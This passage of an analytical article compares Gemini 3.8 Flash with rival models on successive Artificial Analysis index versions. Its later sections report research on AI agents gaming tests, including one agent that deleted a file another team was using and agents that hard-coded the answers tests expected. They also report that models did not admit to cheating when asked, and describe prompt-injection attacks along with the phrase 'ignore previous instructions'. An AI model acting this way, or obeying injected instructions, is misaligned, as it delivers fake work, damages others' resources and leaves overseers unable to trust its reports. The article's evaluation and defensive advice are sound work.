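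Scores from different versions can't be compared, so the table should be read row by row. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Version | In use from | Weight of private tests | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Claude Fable 5.1, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 18% | 59 at $0.58 | 61 at $0.95 | 66 at $3.69 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 40% | – | – | – |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September | 45% | 41 at $1.24 | 47 at $1.99 | 53 at $7.63 |
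| 5.0 | October | about 60% | 31 at $7.77 | – | 49 at about $13 |

### Version 4.2: more private tests

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2 of its index two days after Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added two tests of professional work. One was GDP.pdf, which Google had also used in its launch table. Artificial Analysis ran it on 4,592 pages of documents. Sol passed 28.2% of the tasks and Fable passed 26.2%.

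The other new test, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks set in four business projects that each last several weeks. The model searches files such as spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages, and has up to 500 turns to produce the required documents. Language models grade the result against a checklist and compare it with other models' work.

AA-Briefcase is a held-out test, meaning that Artificial Analysis keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them. In version 4.1.1, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt had private questions or answers, and together they made up 18% of the index's weight. With AA-Briefcase, the share of the weight on private tests rose to 40%.

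To make room, Artificial Analysis cut the weight of GDPval-AA from 20% to 10%, Terminal-Bench from 16% to 10% and τ³-Banking from 14% to 5%. The last cut hurt Gemini in particular, because its 12-point gain on the banking test added 1.7 index points at the old weight but only 0.6 at the new one.

Google was no longer on the new cost frontier, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai shared. It also ranked only seventh when companies were compared by their best model's score. The new tests were only part of the reason, because stronger rivals had appeared in the same few days. Shao reports that Gemini ranked tenth on 3 September, the day before the index changed, and that Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had passed all of Google's models. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was already in the 4.2 ranking, four points above Sol.

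### Version 4.3: Sol becomes both better and cheaper

Version 4.3 of the index followed later in September. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder version 4.0, and replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks. In these tasks, a model carries out office workflows across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It gets partial credit for unfinished work but zero if it does something the task forbids.

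Two small revisions, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, changed how Artificial Analysis judges and rates office work. Since 4.3.1, Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 have judged the comparisons between models' files. One of the three decides each comparison, so a judge that favored its own maker's models could affect about a third of them. The revisions made little difference to Gemini's results. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists it at 41 points and $1.24 on version 4.3, the same as on 4.3.2.

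The next table gives the 4.3.2 results for each effort level. Fable's come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 53 | $7.63 | 78,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 53 | $5.98 | 61,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 51 | $3.91 | 38,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, medium | 49 | $2.98 | 28,000 |
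| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 47 | $2.37 | 22,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, high** | **41** | **$1.24** | **71,000** |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium** | **40** | **$0.93** | **53,000** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 39 | $0.50 | 8,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 33 | $0.26 | 4,000 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, low** | **33** | – | – |

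Sol at high effort beats Gemini by one point and costs 43 cents less. At xhigh, it beats Gemini by three points and costs six cents less. Sol at medium, its default setting, scores two points below Gemini for 40% of the cost.

Gemini produced 71,000 output tokens per task, 2.4 times as many as Sol at max and 5.5 times as many as Sol at high. Sol's output tokens cost 5⅓ times as much, so output cost almost the same per task, about 27 cents on Gemini and 26 cents on Sol at high. Nearly all of the 43-cent difference in total cost per task between the two therefore comes from input and caching, which cost about $0.97 on Gemini and $0.55 on Sol at high. At equal prices, Gemini's input would have cost more than nine times as much as Sol's. More or longer turns on the agentic tasks would explain the greater input.

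However, Gemini's relative cost had hardly changed. It was 61% of the cost of Sol at max on release day and 62% on version 4.3.2. The reversal came from the scores. Gemini had tied with Sol at xhigh in version 4.1.1, but in version 4.3.2 it scored slightly below Sol at high, so customers could now match its score with a cheaper Sol setting.

Gemini's speed didn't make up for this. Artificial Analysis measured 308 tokens per second for Gemini and 68 for Sol at high. At those speeds, Gemini took about 3.8 minutes to generate its output for an average task, and Sol took about 3.2. Gemini had slowed to 141 tokens per second by 13 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Muse Spark 1.3*, and to 131 by early November. Sol at max was running at 102 by the end of October.

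Gemini looks better on the cost of the whole run, which consists mostly of short questions. The run cost $1,623 on Gemini, $2,082 on Sol at xhigh and $1,487 on Sol at high. So a customer who mainly asks single questions would still have saved money by choosing Gemini over Sol at xhigh, but not over Sol at high.

Other rivals had also caught up. GLM-5.3 Flash, which had trailed Gemini by two points in early September, now led it by one and cost $0.25 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 at $0.18 per task. GPT-5.6 Terra, previously a clearly worse buy than Gemini, scored 42 at $1.40. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 at $1.60, which was seven points higher than Gemini for 36 cents more.

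### Fields in which Gemini kept up

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into separate indexes for particular fields. On version 4.3.2, the results were:

| Field | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Claude Fable 5.1, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 52 | 47 | 50 | 60 |
| Economics | 52 | 50 | 53 | 63 |
| Finance and accounting | 47 | 46 | 49 | 56 |
| Healthcare | 42 | 42 | 45 | 58 |
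| Engineering | 43 | 43 | 49 | 56 |
| Strategy and operations | 48 | 51 | 54 | 60 |

Gemini beats Sol at high effort in three of the six fields, ties in two and loses only in strategy and operations. In law, it also beats Sol at max effort. That fits its good results on the legal and finance tests in Google's launch table. A law firm or an accounting department would still have had reason to test Gemini in late September, though Gemini would have cost more per task than Sol at high effort.

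Fable leads Gemini by at least eight points in every field, and by 16 in healthcare, so its lead doesn't depend on one or two unusual tests.

### Version 5.0: Fable at low effort costs less than Gemini

Version 5.0, introduced in October, was a larger change. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam. It halved the weight of GDP.pdf and kept only the hardest 40 problems from a new edition of CritPt. Three tests were new:

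- FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) has 132 changes to open-source programs. It tests whether a change is good enough for the program's maintainers to accept.
- Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) has 70 scientific research tasks that a model completes by typing commands.
- HLE-Diamond (10%) has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

FrontierCode grades programs with held-out tests and, counting it, 60% of the index is private. The share of agentic evaluations also rose to 60%, from 40% in versions 4.2 and 4.3.

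Gemini scored 31 at high effort for $7.77 per task and 30 at medium for $6.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Qwen3.5 4B*. At low effort, it scored 22. High effort, the top setting, now added one point over medium for an extra $1.51 per task.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 50 at xhigh effort, which cost $10.85 per task, and 49 at max. At low effort, it scored 38 and cost $4.47 per task. That was seven points higher than Gemini at high effort and 42% cheaper, even though Fable's list prices for fresh input and output were more than 13 times as high. Fable's most expensive setting cost 2.9 times as much as its cheapest, so max cost about $13 per task.

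Output tokens explain very little of Gemini's higher cost. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)* gives 84 million output tokens for the whole run at medium effort, down from 95 million on version 4.3.2. The cost per task still rose from $0.93 to $6.26.

The weights set an upper limit on the cost of output. CritPt gives each question the most weight of any test, because its 40 questions make up 10% of the index. If Gemini had used all 84 million tokens on those questions, output would have added only 79 cents to the cost per task. Input and caching must therefore account for at least $5.47 of the $6.26, which is enough for 7 million input tokens at the full rate or 73 million from the cache.

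Gemini's cost therefore depends heavily on how often its input came from the cache, a rate that Artificial Analysis measures outside the test run. A lower rate could explain some of the sixfold increase, and a customer whose software uses the cache well might pay much less. Longer tasks must also have contributed, since Fable's cost nearly doubled at both low and xhigh effort.

Gemini's weakness on version 5.0 was mainly in coding and science, which make up half of the main index. It scored 42 on the finance index, which uses the five tests in the other half. If 42 is typical of its results on those five tests, it must have averaged about 20 on the coding and science tests, because its score on the main index was 31.

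Sol has no overall score or cost on version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* gives Sol's scores on four of the component tests: an Elo rating of 1,479 on AA-Briefcase, 60% on AutomationBench-AA, 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 27% on GDP.pdf. These tests make up 35% of the index, and Sol's scores on them would contribute 15.7 points. Sol would then need to average only about 24 on the remaining tests to match Gemini's 31. It probably did, given its six-point lead on the previous version. Its cost per task can't be estimated from these figures.

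### Why did the gap widen?

The new tests were harder, longer and more often private, and any of these could have hurt Gemini more than the flagships. A comparison with other models helps to narrow this down:

| Model and effort | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 or 4.3.2 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 61 | 47 | 14 |
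| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, max | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | 41 | 18 |

Sol at xhigh, Terra and GLM-5.3 Flash all started within two points of Gemini and fell by 15 points. Gemini fell by about three points more. Google tuning it to the older public tests could explain the larger fall, but harder or longer tasks alone can also cause a fall of that size. Sol at low effort fell by 18 points too, although it had the same training as Sol at xhigh.

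**Private tests** can explain only part of the wider gap. Sol's lead over Gemini grew from 2.2 points to about 6, an increase of 3.8. The scores in Google's launch table and the two Terminal-Bench versions allow a rough breakdown:

| Change to the index | Private test? | Effect on Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of 2.1 | No | +1.8 |
| GDP.pdf added | No | +0.5 |
| Weight of GDPval-AA halved | No | −0.8 |
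| Everything else, including AA-Briefcase | Mostly | +2.3 |
| Total | | +3.8 |

The largest single item, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is public. On its official leaderboard, Gemini was the only one of the three models run in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness. Artificial Analysis ran every model in that harness, and Sol scored 39.9%, slightly more than its official 37.3% in Codex. The choice of harness therefore doesn't explain why Gemini's official score of 19.1% is lower than Sol's.

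That leaves at most about 2.3 points for the private tests. AA-Briefcase could account for about half of that if Gemini trailed Sol there by 165 Elo points, as it did on GDPval-AA. Sol's lead is rounded, so the last row could be off by up to a point.

Harder tasks almost certainly contributed to Gemini's further loss of ground to Fable. Between versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the index, Fable fell by four points at max effort and by nine at low effort, although its training was the same at both effort levels. Gemini fell by ten. Its larger drop therefore looks like what would happen to any model that is weaker on difficult work, and tuning isn't needed to explain it.

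The earlier version change fits this pattern less well, because Fable fell 11 points at low effort and 13 at max. More reasoning helps on only some difficult tests.

**Longer tasks** had the clearest effect on cost. The cost per task doubled for all three models between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, even though the weight of agentic evaluations fell from half to 40%, so the agentic tasks must have become much longer. Length probably lowered Gemini's score too, but nobody has measured this separately.

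The figures can't fully separate the three causes, because many of the new tests combine them. AA-Briefcase is private, difficult and up to 500 turns long, so a poor result could come from any of the three. Running the models on both the public and private tasks of AutomationBench, with the same scoring rules, would best isolate the effect of privacy. If Gemini did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and its rivals didn't, that would be good evidence of tuning.

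### The models that replaced them

All three models had successors by late November. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the first, GPT-6 Astra, matched Fable's 53 on version 4.3 at $3.26 per task, less than half Fable's cost. Both models cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later listed the model at 57 points and $6.24 per task, probably on version 5.0 or a revision of it. At low effort, it cost $1.42 per task. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol. Amplifying, a model-pricing site, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the index when it came out. It also found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, scored slightly higher than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon and cost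 about 17% less per task.

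## What do score and cost leave out about reliability?

In a December 2026 test of how AI agents carry out ordinary tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of its runs, more than any of the other 19 models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The Intelligence Index doesn't measure this behavior, and the cost per task doesn't include the work of finding and redoing a job that only looks finished.

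### What counts as cheating

The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means that the agent satisfies the measure of its success without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three forms: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

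In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, where several teams keep files they reuse when assembling their programs. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check of free space alone would have passed the agent.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a form of reward hacking that programmers are more likely to encounter. Agents write the answers that automatic tests expect directly into the program. If a test checks that the tax on $1,000 comes to $210, the agent can write a program that returns 210 for that input and nonsense for every other.

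### How Gray Swan ran the test

Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each scenario variant five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the tasks private.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
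| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | **62.8%** |

Neither Gray Swan's front page nor Faisal's account gives a cheating rate for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so this comparison uses their successors. That may be unfair to Gemini, because newer models tend to cheat less. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models were all below 20%. The fairest comparison in the table is with Opus 5, which was already on sale when Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 cheated less than a quarter as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

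GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in a different test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked five models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems under clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol broke or dodged the rules in 12.6% of 475 runs, and that the other four models did so in 7.8% to 14.1%. None of the five was a Gemini model, and the tasks were all about hacking, so Sol's 12.6% can't be compared with Gemini's 62.8%. But it is a reason not to assume that GPT-5.6 Sol was as well behaved as GPT-6.2 Sol.

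With only 25 scenarios, the cheating rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gemini's interval would be widest, at about 44% to 82%, if it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest. Gemini may therefore cheat no more than Grok 4.7, but chance can't explain how much more it cheated than the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models come first. However, Google cites Gray Swan's measurements when they favor Gemini.

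A test of cheating needs tasks with a tempting shortcut, and many everyday requests, such as summarizing a report, offer little to cheat on. The 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that Gemini will fake that share of an ordinary customer's jobs. The risk is highest when an agent works alone for a long time and an automatic check decides whether it has finished.

### What a hidden failure costs

A customer who knows a job has failed can repair it or send it to a better model. When an agent passes the check by cheating, somebody first has to discover the fault, perhaps after other people have built on the work.

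This is a particular problem for customers who try Gemini first and send only its failures to Fable. In the earlier invented example, Gemini failed 30 tasks in every 100, and the two models together cost an average of $1.69 per task. Suppose that Gemini passes the checks on ten of those 30 by cheating. Those ten are not sent to Fable, so the average bill falls to $1.32 and the arrangement looks better. But if a visible failure costs $20 to repair and a hidden one costs $100, the full cost per task rises from $4.69 to $13.32. Fable alone would cost $6.69 if none of its own failures were hidden.

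Checking every result by hand is expensive too. At $60 an hour, two minutes of a person's time cost $2, more than three times the price of an average task on Gemini. Three minutes cost $3, nearly as much as the price difference between Gemini and Fable. Fable's work also needs checking, so only the extra checks that Gemini requires reduce its price advantage.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable substitute. The UK's AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. MIRI cites the researcher Thaman, who found an explicit rationale for cheating in 72% of cases. Software that reads the reasoning may therefore catch many cheats, but a customer can't count on it to catch them all.

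Instructions and shared records also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

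The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These results suggest two easy precautions. Customers can keep some of their tests hidden from the agent, which would expose most programs that hard-code the expected answers. When they pass a failed job from Gemini to a stronger model, they can also have that model start from a clean copy, because it may imitate a shortcut it finds in the record of the first attempt.

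### Did cheating raise Gemini's index score?

Gray Swan's figures do not show that Gemini cheated in the Intelligence Index runs, because the tasks were different. Much of the index also gives models little opportunity to cheat, since a model answering exam questions without tools cannot delete files or tamper with a scorer.

The agentic evaluations are more exposed to cheating. AISI warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. Terminal-Bench, which is checked automatically, is probably the easiest part of the September index to cheat on. Five falsely solved tasks there would have added only 0.9 points to Gemini's 59, but that is a large part of the difference between Gemini and the models next to it. Any cheating by those models would have raised their scores too. Someone would have to read the records of the runs to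 find out whether any of the models cheated.

### Wrong answers

Gemini has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, which makes up 12% of the September index. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Gemini gave a wrong answer to about 55% instead of declining, compared with 72.6% for Fable.

That sounds like a clear win for Gemini, but Fable answers more questions correctly in the first place, 67.2% compared with about 55%. The two figures together give the number of wrong answers:

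| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 55 | 67 |
| Wrong answers | about 25 | 24 |
| Share of these answers that are correct | about 69% | 74% |

Fable therefore gives about 12 more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Gemini is more likely to decline a question it can't answer, but there are more questions it can't answer. Declining helps most on obscure subjects where both models lack the facts. For example, a lawyer who asks about a little-known case is better off with no answer than with an invented one.

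Fable 5.1 is also less cautious than Fable 5, the model it replaced. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 gave roughly two more correct answers and two more wrong ones per 100. The two models were level on Artificial Analysis's separate AA-Omniscience score, which combines accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis's September article doesn't include a hallucination rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

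### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) uses the example of an agent that summarizes its user's latest emails. If one of the emails contains a hidden order to forward private documents to a stranger, a vulnerable agent may obey it.

Google says that the Gemini 3.8 models made a "significant leap" in robustness against such attacks, as measured by an outside tester, which Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* identifies as Gray Swan. The leap is over earlier Gemini models, so it doesn't establish that 3.8 Flash resists attacks better than Fable or Sol.

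Google's later models do very well on this test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The chance was slightly higher for Claude models and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The article has no figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

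If every attack has the same independent chance of success, those rates correspond to about 0.16% per attack for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Even against Argon, at least one of 1,000 attacks would probably succeed, so an agent that reads email from strangers shouldn't also have unrestricted access to payments or private files. Attackers are also improving. Kolter told TechCrunch that a simple order to ignore previous instructions used to work, but they now write elaborate passages of text and code that look like part of the agent's task.

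Resisting attackers and working honestly are separate qualities. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheats far more often than OpenAI's latest models, although it belongs to the same generation as Argon and Carbon. Hydrogen may still be a safer choice for 3.8 Flash customers at the same price from January, since it cheats less than a third as often as 3.8 Flash.

### Weaknesses in Google's own tests

Google's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash reports that in automatic safety tests in several languages, the share of responses that broke Google's content rules was 5.4 percentage points higher than with 3.7 Flash. Results improved by 0.4 points on the main text safety test and did not change on the image test. The model also refused harmless requests 1.1 points more often.

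Google calls the decline in other languages slight. Its staff reviewed the flagged responses and found nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. Specialists outside the development team tried to provoke harmful answers and found the model about as safe as 3.7 Flash or safer.

The card gives only the change from 3.7 Flash, not the rates themselves. An increase from 1% to 6.4% would be much more alarming than one from 30% to 35.4%, and readers can't tell from the card which is closer to the truth. The card also doesn't compare the model with Fable or Sol. The Intelligence Index doesn't help here because it is mainly in English. A company that serves customers in Polish or Thai would need to test the model in those languages.

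Google also warns in the model card that Gemini's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some fields but only to January 2025 in others. Without a web search, Gemini may therefore describe a law or software library as it stood more than a year and a half before the model's release. Google also mentions occasional slowness and timeouts, so programs that depend on the model should be able to retry requests.
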